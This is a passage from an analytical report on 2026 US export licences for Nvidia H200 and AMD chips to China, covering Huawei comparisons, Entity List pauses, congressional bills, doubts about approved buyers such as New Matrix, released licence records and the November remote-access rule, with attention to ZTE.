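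| 910Cs made in a year | Total TPP | All licensed chips, compared with Huawei | 200,000 H200s, compared with Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2.4 billion | 5.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 600,000 | 7.2 billion | 1.9 times | 0.4 times |
| 3 million | 36 billion | 0.4 times | 0.1 times |

The table leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and does not account for differences in memory and software. On the middle estimate, the licensed chips would provide almost twice as much computing power as a year of 910C production. Even on the White House's estimate, they would add about 40%. The case that the sales are harmless is therefore strongest if Huawei will make millions of chips.

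At 8-bit precision, the 880,000 H200s provide about as much computing power as 350,000 of the latest Blackwell chips, fewer than a single very large American data centre can hold. The licences could greatly expand what a few Chinese companies can train without giving China as much computing power as the United States.

The effect of selling H200s to Chinese firms depends largely on whether each one replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. If Huawei could make more chips than it could sell, each H200 might take away a sale, and China would gain only the difference in quality. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, nearly all of the H200's computing power adds to China's total. The evidence from 2026 favours the second case. The Chinese government's July plan to allow some H200 imports was a response to a chip shortage.

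The critics therefore have the stronger case on computing power in the short run. The software argument is harder to test, because it is about habits that form over years. Chinese companies' huge H200 orders, more than three years after the first controls, suggest that many developers still preferred Nvidia's platform even without regular access to its best chips. That preference may be worth protecting, or it may last fairly well without new sales. Either way, a few hundred thousand chips that companies may use only for training would not keep Huawei out of the rest of the market.

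### Export controls during the trade truce

The H200 licences were part of a wider softening of US export policy towards China after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. BIS had last added companies to the Entity List on 8 October, when 19 of its 29 new entries were in China, according to International Trade Insights. From 2018 to 2024 it had added names every 35 days on average. Koren and Spicher found in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that it then added none in the eight months to 26 June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. Meeks complained on 14 July that BIS had still added no new Chinese entries, and none appear to have been reported since.

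In June two people told Reuters that the interagency committee in charge of the Entity List had approved adding more than 100 companies, but that the Commerce Department had not published the additions, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). The companies included DeepSeek and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. Several sources said Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. BIS did not explain why the approved companies had not been listed, and said only that it used many tools every day against "bad actors". The sources are unnamed, but their account fits the public record.

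Sellers of H200s have to check buyers only against the published list, so a company that the committee has approved for listing still passes until BIS publishes its name. DeepSeek is the clearest case. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, yet in July 2026 the Chinese government told the company it might soon be allowed to buy H200s. BIS could still refuse a licence, but it would have to do so without the listing that its committee had approved.

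Another Reuters source said officials had identified dozens of companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Their absence from the list may be the most serious omission, because without a listing an American supplier might not know such a company's history. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco later changed its name more than once and BIS had to update the entry each time, so a list without new additions soon misses companies like this.

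Leaving CXMT off the list also weakens the administration's case for selling the H200. Huawei needs more fast memory to make more AI chips, and CXMT is the most obvious Chinese company to supply it. Officials who want to hold Huawei back therefore have good reason to restrict CXMT's access to American technology.

The reports named only a few of the companies, and ZTE was not one of them. But ZTE's absence from the Entity List is weaker evidence of good conduct while BIS is not adding any Chinese companies to the list.

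In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Before that, a listed company could avoid some restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with another name. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that this "affiliates rule" covered 20,000 more companies in China alone. The Chinese government retaliated, and after the Busan meeting BIS suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

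The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and BIS extended it only to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). On the same day, the Chinese government extended its own suspension of tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies by two months, according to a report in the state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). The matching dates show that both governments treat the affiliates rule as part of the trade truce.

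The affiliates rule would probably not affect ZTE. Its largest shareholder is a holding company that owns about 20% of it. Even if all of the holding company's owners were on the Entity List, that stake would be well below the rule's threshold.

Delaying the listing of some companies may be justified if it keeps China from restricting processed rare earths, which American car, chip and weapons makers need. China controls most of the world's supply and had shown that it would restrict access in response to US controls. It is less clear that the H200 licences belonged in the same bargain, since the Chinese government spent months keeping the chips out.

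### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to restrict H200 sales by law, so that a president could not relax the limits in trade talks. None of their bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Meeks's bill, December 2025 | Ban sales of advanced AI chips, including the H200, to countries of concern | No committee vote by late January 2026 |
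| SAFE Chips Act, December 2025 | Block licences for chips better than those China could already buy, for 30 months | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales, as it can with arms sales | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |
| H.R. 8284 | Require a presumption of denial for sensitive technology | Before the same committee in April 2026 |
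| H.R. 8285 | Require a competitive market review of some licence applications | Same committee approved it 44–0 in April 2026 |

The committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, wrote the OVERWATCH Act. He said the final text drew partly on technical advice from the administration, according to Roll Call (2026). Meeks supported it because it would stop Blackwell sales, although he would have preferred to ban the H200 as well. Under the bill, Congress could block an H200 sale only by passing a resolution, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Congress has never managed on an arms sale.

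Michael McCaul, a former chair of the committee, introduced H.R. 8284, which could affect the H200 more directly by reversing the January change to case-by-case review, depending on which technology counts as sensitive. McCaul also backed the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking equipment (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). FDD Action favours this approach because Chinese foundries depend on the Dutch company ASML to constantly service their existing lithography machines. Restricting that equipment would limit Huawei's output without selling China better chips.

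The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) records the committee vote on H.R. 8285. A competitive market review would give the exporter an argument for a licence if it found that Huawei offered a comparable chip, but would undermine one of the main reasons for selling if it found that Huawei did not.

By July supporters were also considering the annual defence bill, which is often used to pass measures that would struggle alone, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly (2026). Such attempts have often failed, as the Senate's ZTE amendment did in 2018. In 2025 negotiators left the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, out of the bill. A month later BIS included a similar priority in its H200 rule.

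Political hostility toward Nvidia grew in November. Huang resigned after admitting to an affair, following reports that linked him to a Chinese businesswoman and claimed that the relationship had exposed Nvidia to security risks. The Chinese government said allegations that its intelligence services had targeted him were smears. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then publicly accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, according to PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and Trump took credit for his return.

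According to The Star's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026), analysts expected the affair to increase support in both parties for tighter controls, although it has no bearing on how powerful the H200 is or who should have it. Democrats will control the Congress that meets in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

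## Doubts about the approved buyers, September to November 2026

In autumn 2026, the argument over H200 sales turned to the companies that BIS had approved. New York Times reporters visited the registered addresses of two of them, Maginfra and New Matrix, and found no sign that either company operated there. On 19 November, a House committee published BIS records of the approved sales. The same day, news came out that the head of BIS had reportedly pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster. None of this coverage appears to include allegations against ZTE.

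### Two empty addresses

In the same July story that named ZTE Kangxun, Reuters reported that the server maker Maginfra had been cleared to buy H200s. In September the Times reported that Maginfra's registered office also seemed to be deserted, according to a Taiwanese summary of the newspaper's findings, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026).

On 7 November, the Times published its findings on New Matrix, a company the Commerce Department had cleared earlier in the year to build H200s into AI servers. Its registered address is in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their Times article, describe a hollow grey building with wires hanging from the ceiling where the lights should be. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had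 no record of it. The company was 17 months old, so it was founded in about June 2025, half a year before Trump agreed to the H200 sales. AiSeek noted that its website showed no employees, vacancies or company history.

An empty registered address is a warning sign, but it can have an ordinary explanation. A Chinese company may register in a district that offers tax breaks and work somewhere else, and a server maker's factory is often far from its office. New Matrix also had little reason to pay for furnished premises while Chinese officials were keeping the chips out. It is harder to explain why the company left so few traces anywhere else. Building AI servers takes engineers, test equipment and suppliers, and a company hiring and buying for that work would normally advertise jobs or appear in partners' announcements.

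Nvidia had to give BIS an address for every party to a sale, but no report appears to have compared the one it gave for New Matrix with the one the Times visited. That comparison would help to settle the matter. If the addresses match, BIS approved an assembler that had no place to do the work. The visit would be much weaker evidence of that if Nvidia listed a working factory elsewhere.

### The reported links to Inspur and Wise Road

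The Times also looked into who was behind the two companies. Analysts thought Maginfra might be an offshoot of Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation.

The newspaper had Chinese company registration records linking New Matrix's owner to a private equity fund that the US had blacklisted in 2024. Times of AI and others identified the fund as Wise Road, which BIS had listed for helping the Chinese government's efforts to buy chipmakers abroad. Two analysts said New Matrix might be a front set up by companies connected to the fund. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* adds that executives of the two firms often had links to other companies under US sanctions for supplying China's military.

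| | Maginfra | New Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Reported US clearance | To buy H200s | To build H200s into servers |
| Registered office | Apparently deserted | Empty and unfinished |
| Blacklisted company it may be tied to | Inspur | Wise Road |
| Main evidence for the tie | Analysts' opinion | Registration records and analysts' opinion |
| Public evidence of diversion | None | None |

The evidence of a tie is therefore stronger for New Matrix, though a link between owners can mean anything from full control to a small shared investment. As 彭 points out, the analysts inferred that New Matrix is a front, and no government has confirmed it. Nobody had been charged when the article came out.

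The approvals may have been legal even if both ties are real. While the affiliates rule is suspended, the Entity List's restrictions do not automatically apply to a buyer because a company on the list owns it. A wholly owned subsidiary of Inspur could pass a check against the published list, although BIS could still refuse the licence because of who owned the buyer.

How much harm a front company could do also depends on the two companies' role in the sales. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that Maginfra, New Matrix and a third company, Aivres Systems, appeared on multiple Nvidia applications. Aivres is a California server maker that grew out of Inspur's American business. Repeated appearances are more likely if the companies build servers for several customers than if they keep the chips for themselves.

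An assembler would struggle to steal a whole order, because a large internet company would notice if its servers never arrived. The assembler could still keep some chips by reporting them as faulty or by ordering more than its customers needed. If these companies are fronts, the likelier purpose is to let a blacklisted manufacturer keep building and selling Nvidia servers under another name. The US would have good reason to object, since the Entity List exists to cut off such business. But that is a different problem from H200s ending up in a military laboratory, which the word "smuggling" tends to suggest.

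### The replies

New Matrix and Maginfra did not respond to the Times. The Commerce Department said it carefully assessed the national security risks of every application. It also cited its penalties for export violations in 2025 and the more than 90 enforcement staff it had hired in 2026.

The penalties and the new staff are irrelevant to these two companies, because enforcement mostly deals with what happens after BIS has issued a licence. Confidentiality rules limit what the department can say about a particular licence, including what it knew about New Matrix when it approved the company. They also protect the department from embarrassment if it knew very little.

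Nvidia replied that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to rely on American technology, much as Jensen Huang had argued before. The reply did not address whether New Matrix was a real business. Nvidia was better placed than most to find out, since it named New Matrix in its applications and would have had to send it the chips.

Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she had "a ton of concerns" that neither the department nor Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the licence terms.

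### The records of 19 November

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records after the committee voted to make them public. The 2018 export control law lets the committee disclose such confidential records if it decides that withholding them would be against the national interest. Mast called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

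The records cover applications for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. According to J News Network, whose story is by an automated reporter but gives the same approval total as other coverage, BIS's summary had these totals on 11 May:

Chips requested: 3,444,160

Chips approved: 879,868, across 21 applications

Share approved: 25.5%

The table below lists the named recipients, combined by corporate group. The last column shows which companies the committee said are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

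| Group | Chips approved | Share of total | On the Pentagon's 2026 list, according to the committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% | Yes |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17.0% | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | Yes |
| DiDi | 75,000 | 8.5% | Not mentioned |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 | 8.5% | Not mentioned |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Recipients not named in the coverage | 307,868 | 35.0% | Unknown |

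The approvals for named recipients covered 300,000 AMD chips and 272,000 Nvidia chips, although the public argument has been about Nvidia.

The totals fit fairly well with Reuters' May report, summarised by The Decoder, of roughly ten H200 buyers. Five of the named recipients were buying from Nvidia, and five more buying the limit of 75,000 chips each could account for the rest. But BIS had approved 21 applications by then, so some companies may have had several approvals, or there may have been more small buyers than Reuters knew about. By November, more than 20 Chinese companies had passed the review, according to the Times, and the full list was still not public.

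Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that, based on the records, BIS seemed to have approved about one chip in four and was not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr. A BIS spokesperson also said that Congress had received information on refusals as well as approvals.

The ratio is weak evidence of careful vetting, however, because the limit of 75,000 chips per buyer would explain much of it. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, 13% of all the chips in the records. Tencent's approval covered 75,000 Nvidia chips, so the limit alone could account for a cut of 370,000. A uniform limit reduces how many chips any one company can misuse, but officials can apply it without learning anything about the company. Some applications may also still have been pending on 11 May.

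As EconoTimes notes, the records do not show what reached China, because the marking "Approved, not shipped" gives the status only as of 11 May. Some deliveries followed, and Nvidia told reporters in November that it had since stopped shipping the chip to China.

In the release, Mast said of the two companies in the Times reports, "Both are fake companies," and added that it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's own announcement was more careful, calling them "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Its summary document referred to public reports that had raised questions about diversion, so the committee seems to have relied at least partly on the newspaper's work, and its statements should not count as separate confirmation. The records do show, however, that Nvidia named the companies in its applications.

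The committee also pointed out that every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Sellers naturally describe their own customers as low risk, so this does not show that the companies lied, but it made the rating useless to BIS for telling buyers apart. Officials had to work out for themselves how the risk differed between BYD, a famous carmaker asking for a few thousand chips, and an assembler less than a year old.

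### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The four groups that the committee identified as Chinese military companies received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. AsiaOne reported that McGuire, the former US official who had argued against the H200 sales, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. McGuire said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

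The figure is right for approvals, but the records do not show that anyone had sent those chips. The timing also weakens the criticism. Inquisitr cites a Bloomberg Law report that some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in the version it published on 10 June 2026, a month after the date of the BIS tables. When BIS made its decisions, the figures were:

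Chips for groups already on the list: 150,000, or 17%

Chips for groups added in June: 122,000, or 14%

BIS could not have found Alibaba on the list because the company had not yet been added. But the Defense Department, which writes the list, also reviews export licences, and adding a large company takes time. Its officials probably had much of their evidence about Alibaba, Baidu and BYD while these applications were open. Knowing whether they recommended refusal, and whether BIS overruled them, would be more informative than knowing the dates.

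Tencent is the critics' clearest example, because BIS twice approved the maximum number of chips for it while it was on the list. The January rule allows this, and the list's criteria are broad. But the department had publicly linked Tencent to China's military, and no one has explained why Tencent did not at least get a smaller allowance than ByteDance.

### The reported pressure on BIS staff

The Information reported in November, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China. Two of the people said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over the objections of other departments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

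Telling officials to work faster is not improper in itself, especially when companies have been waiting for months. Approving a sale over an objection can be lawful, because the interagency Operating Committee and the appeals above it exist to settle such disagreements. An instruction from Kessler would be more serious if it came before the committee had considered the objection, or if it required staff to ignore evidence about a buyer. Stanciuc's account does not show whether either happened or identify any company whose application Kessler hurried. A department might have seen little point in appealing to Trump, who had announced the sales himself.

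The Commerce Department does not appear to have publicly answered the claim about Kessler. On the day of the report, it defended its H200 licensing in general, saying that the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involved consultation among several agencies. That statement does not contradict The Information's sources, because Kessler could have consulted the other departments and then overruled them.

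A few months earlier, Kessler had faced almost the opposite complaint. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that he had insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas previous heads of the bureau had rarely dealt with individual applications. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, many of them routine. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say too, and had delayed matters ranging from chip licences to staff travel.

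The two accounts could both be true, because an official who controls every licence can delay most of them and speed up the ones that matter to the administration. "Recent months" in a November article also probably means the summer and autumn, after the spring delays. If so, the pressure came too late to affect most of the 879,868 chips in the released records, and the later approvals are a greater concern.

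A shortage of staff would have made any rush riskier. BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. It was also handling extra work from the administration's tariff investigations. Looking into an obscure Chinese company takes an experienced officer's time, and that work is easy to cut when a superior wants a decision.

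### What this says about the vetting

Under the January rule in the Federal Register, BIS and the other departments base their decisions on the records and information they receive during the application. If the company receiving the chips is a front, its description of its know-your-customer checks is worthless, and officials have to discover the problem some other way.

BIS staff could not easily have visited New Matrix, because BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site, whereas a reporter can walk into an industrial park and ask at the reception desk. But they could have checked the company's ownership from Washington, using the same Chinese company registration data as the Times, and looked at its website in a few minutes. Either BIS did not make these basic checks, or it made them and approved New Matrix anyway, perhaps because it had reassuring information that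 has not become public.

The first explanation seems more likely, given how few staff BIS had and how little it could learn from applicants' risk ratings. But two doubtful companies out of more than 20 do not give a failure rate for the whole system, because reporters had good reason to start with the names nobody recognised. Most of the chips for identified recipients were for companies whose existence is not in doubt. However, a bad assembler could do more damage than a bad buyer, because it could handle chips under several customers' licences. The number of chips that were to pass through New Matrix has not been reported.

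The Times findings also do not show that the system fails in the same way for large buyers. Officials already know who Tencent and Alibaba are, but have to judge what the companies will do with the chips and who else will use them. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". That suspicion is reasonable after New Matrix, but the released totals cannot confirm it because they show only the results of the reviews.

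The committee's other inquiries into Nvidia mostly do not concern the approved buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), published on 2 December, includes questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials have investigated over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed is not among the named recipients of the H200 licences, so its case is poor evidence of how BIS checked those recipients.

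### ZTE and the two companies

The only reported connection between ZTE and Maginfra is that Reuters named both in the same July story. There appears to be no report linking ZTE to New Matrix, Inspur's alleged offshoots or Wise Road, and the committee did not list ZTE as a possible smuggling front.

ZTE would also easily pass the tests that New Matrix failed, because it is clearly a real company. The doubts about ZTE come from its past exports and false statements, which BIS knows well.

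The weaknesses in the vetting could still have affected ZTE's application. If BIS did not look up New Matrix's owners, it may not have asked the harder questions about ZTE's affiliates and customers. But someone is more likely to have asked them about ZTE, because several departments have long files on the company. If BIS approved the sale after 11 May, it may also have done so during the months when Kessler was reportedly hurrying his staff, though there is no evidence that he took an interest in ZTE's case.

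The released records may also explain why press coverage did not name ZTE among the recipients. Maginfra and New Matrix appeared on Nvidia's applications, but the coverage did not name them as recipients either. If ZTE Kangxun was going to build servers for other companies, BIS may have counted the chips under the customers' names. In that case, ZTE's absence from the list would not indicate when BIS approved it.

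## Deliveries, new rules and Nvidia's halt, August to December 2026

Nvidia sold about $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China between late July and late October 2026, probably 70,000 to 90,000 H200s. In November it said it had stopped shipping them. The known recipients are large internet companies, and no report appears to name ZTE or ZTE Kangxun among them.

### The first deliveries

In August, news came out that ByteDance and Tencent could each bring about 10,000 H200s into mainland China. The Chinese government let the chips in under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), so one approval did not guarantee the next.

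Ten thousand H200s could train a model with 70 billion weights in under three weeks, by the same calculation used for ZTE's possible training needs. But a company with US permission to buy 75,000 chips had received only 13% of them.

More companies received deliveries in the autumn, though not in larger amounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites one person as saying that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means three to five, they obtained 30,000 to 50,000 chips in total. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had come through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many.

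Prices suggest that supply remained far below demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this was a quote, not a confirmed sale. It also cites a university purchasing record from 21 October listing two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, well over twice the $27,000 that Chinese companies had agreed to pay Nvidia in late 2025.

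ZTE is not an internet company, so it does not fit Reuters' description of the recipients. It could still have handled some of the chips, because the reports do not say who built them into servers. Buying on the unofficial market would be very risky for ZTE, because it would violate the company's 2018 settlement and could cut it off from all American goods for ten years. A university that buys two smuggled cards faces less risk, since BIS may never pursue it.

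### Chips held outside the mainland

James also reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China. This is hard to reconcile with the January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which offers the easier review only for users in China or Macau. ArentFox Schiff notes that the easier review also excludes re-exports, so Tencent could not import its remaining H200s into China and then send them to a data centre in Malaysia.

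Hong Kong is a way around the problem. It is a separate customs territory from the mainland, but US export rules treat it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip in Hong Kong therefore counts as in China under the US licence but outside the mainland under the Chinese import rules. Macau would work the same way.

This probably helps to explain where the chips went. Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. The Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. A company could in principle run its chips in Hong Kong, but land there is scarce and expensive.

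James put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, whereas Reuters had reported a limit of 75,000 in May. The lower figure is better supported, because BIS's own tables show several approvals for exactly 75,000 chips and no named buyer with approval for more from a single chipmaker. The higher figure does not match the combined allowances either, since ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed 150,000 chips when their subsidiaries' AMD purchases are included. But the tables stop at 11 May, and BIS could have raised the limit over the summer. Whichever limit applied, Chinese import policy held deliveries to about 10,000 chips per company.

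### How many chips Nvidia sold

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of "licensed Hopper" data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kress did not say how many chips it covered. At the late-2025 price of about $27,000, a rough estimate is:

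Chips sold: $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000

Share of the approved total: 89,000 ÷ 879,868 = about 10%

Tariff: 25% × $2.4 billion = $600 million

This assumes that all the revenue came from H200s, that the price had not changed, and that Nvidia declared the full sale price at US customs. Each assumption could be wrong. Some of the revenue may have come from the H20, which is also a licensed Hopper chip. Nvidia may also have raised its price to cover the tariff. If it charged $33,750 ($27,000 plus 25%), it sold about 71,000 chips and the tariff came to about $480 million.

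The share is also too low for Nvidia's own licences, because the approved total includes at least 300,000 AMD chips. That leaves at most 580,000 for Nvidia, of which 89,000 is about 15%. The true share may differ, because BIS approved more buyers after May.

The estimate of 70,000 to 90,000 chips is higher than the 30,000 to 50,000 that Reuters' source described. The difference could be chips that customers had bought but had to leave in Hong Kong, or deliveries to companies that the source did not know about.

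The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to explain. At $27,000 each they would be worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, and they would outnumber all the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by 11 May. The stockpile and sales figures could both be right if Nvidia still owned most of the chips and some of the licences were issued after May. A company does not normally count goods as sold until a customer takes control of them. The sources may also have overestimated the stockpile, or part of it may have come through other channels. Nvidia's sales figure is more reliable because the company gave it to investors, while the stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people.

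### The May guidance on foreign subsidiaries

While the chips for China were held up, BIS was also dealing with Chinese companies that used American chips abroad. On 31 May 2026 it published guidance on their foreign subsidiaries. A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the recipient is elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023, when the chip limits BIS had rewritten in October took effect.

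BIS had to restate the requirement because of how it had dropped the Biden administration's worldwide "diffusion rule", which had repeated some older requirements. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, companies could not be sure which of the older requirements still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese companies may have used the gap to buy Blackwell chips without licences, but also notes that Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

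The officials have the better legal argument, because a decision not to enforce one rule does not cancel an earlier one. But BIS added to the confusion by leaving the matter unclear for a year. It was also lenient about chips already in use. Genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing them until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Bill Huizenga complained about this leniency at the July hearing.

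The guidance did not affect a licensed sale to ZTE in China.

### The November rule

The guidance left a larger gap, because a Chinese company could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a company in Shenzhen that was not allowed to buy them.

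The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which it released on 16 November and which took effect three days later. An interim final rule applies immediately, though the public can still comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule has four main parts:

| Part of the rule | What it does | Likely effect on ZTE |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Requires a licence for AI chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Makes it harder to rent computing power abroad |
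| Five countries | Requires a licence for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except to American companies that meet reporting conditions | Small, because ZTE's subsidiaries there already needed one |
| Chip manufacturing | Gives foundries fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip | Could make it harder to have ZTE's own chips made abroad |
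| Diffusion rule | Formally cancels it | None |

The remote-access part applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, by Morrison Foerster's reading. That is a low threshold:

H200s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758

GB300s (Blackwell): 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

An operator that rents more than about 95 eight-chip H200 servers to Chinese customers is therefore over the limit. It cannot avoid the limit by splitting the servers between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

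The requirement also applies if an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. If a data centre in Thailand bought 2,000 H200s for Thai customers and later rented them all to ZTE, the operator would need a licence for the change, even if it had not been involved in the original export. Operators that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

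BIS reviews these remote-access applications case by case, but ZTE owning H200s in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. BIS is therefore more open to a foreign operator renting the chips to ZTE there. The difference makes some sense, because an independent operator can cut off a customer or show its records to BIS, but that only helps if the operator is really independent of the Chinese company.

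The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance or Alibaba, but it is of little use to a maker of network equipment. An operator would also have trouble proving that a customer used its chips only for recommendations.

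The manufacturing part of the rule could affect ZTE more than the press coverage suggests. Foundries have to presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre AI chips, which need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to show this, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. ZTE designs computing chips and wants to use more of them. If it needed a foundry outside China to make an advanced one, the foundry might now have to get a licence first.

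### The origin of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI, says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an odd way for an agency to announce a major rule, but it fits the dispute that month between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how well Commerce had kept chips out of China.

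Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. The scandal may have affected the timing, but it probably wasn't the reason for the rule. Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited", and amendments to ten parts of the export regulations would be difficult to write in a few days.

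Lawyers expect challenges to some of it. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers were legal. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to object if BIS now treats those deals as violations.

### Whether the new rule affects H200 licences

The rule's summary does not mention the H200, cancel any licence or withdraw the January policy. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. The H200 sales do not strictly contradict that, since the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

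The new rule partly overlaps with the licences, however. Its remote-access part covers the H200, and although the summary refers to overseas data centres, the detailed description refers to data centres "wherever located", which, read literally, includes those in China. If ZTE received more than 758 H200s for its own research and later rented them to other Chinese companies, it might need a new licence under this rule. The January rule already required the seller to describe the intended remote users, so the overlap would matter mainly when a buyer changed its plans.

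The rule increases the value of a direct licence. Before November, a Chinese company that could not import H200s could rent better chips in Malaysia. If BIS enforces the rule well, renting becomes much harder, and licensed chips in China become one of the few legal sources of large-scale American computing power.

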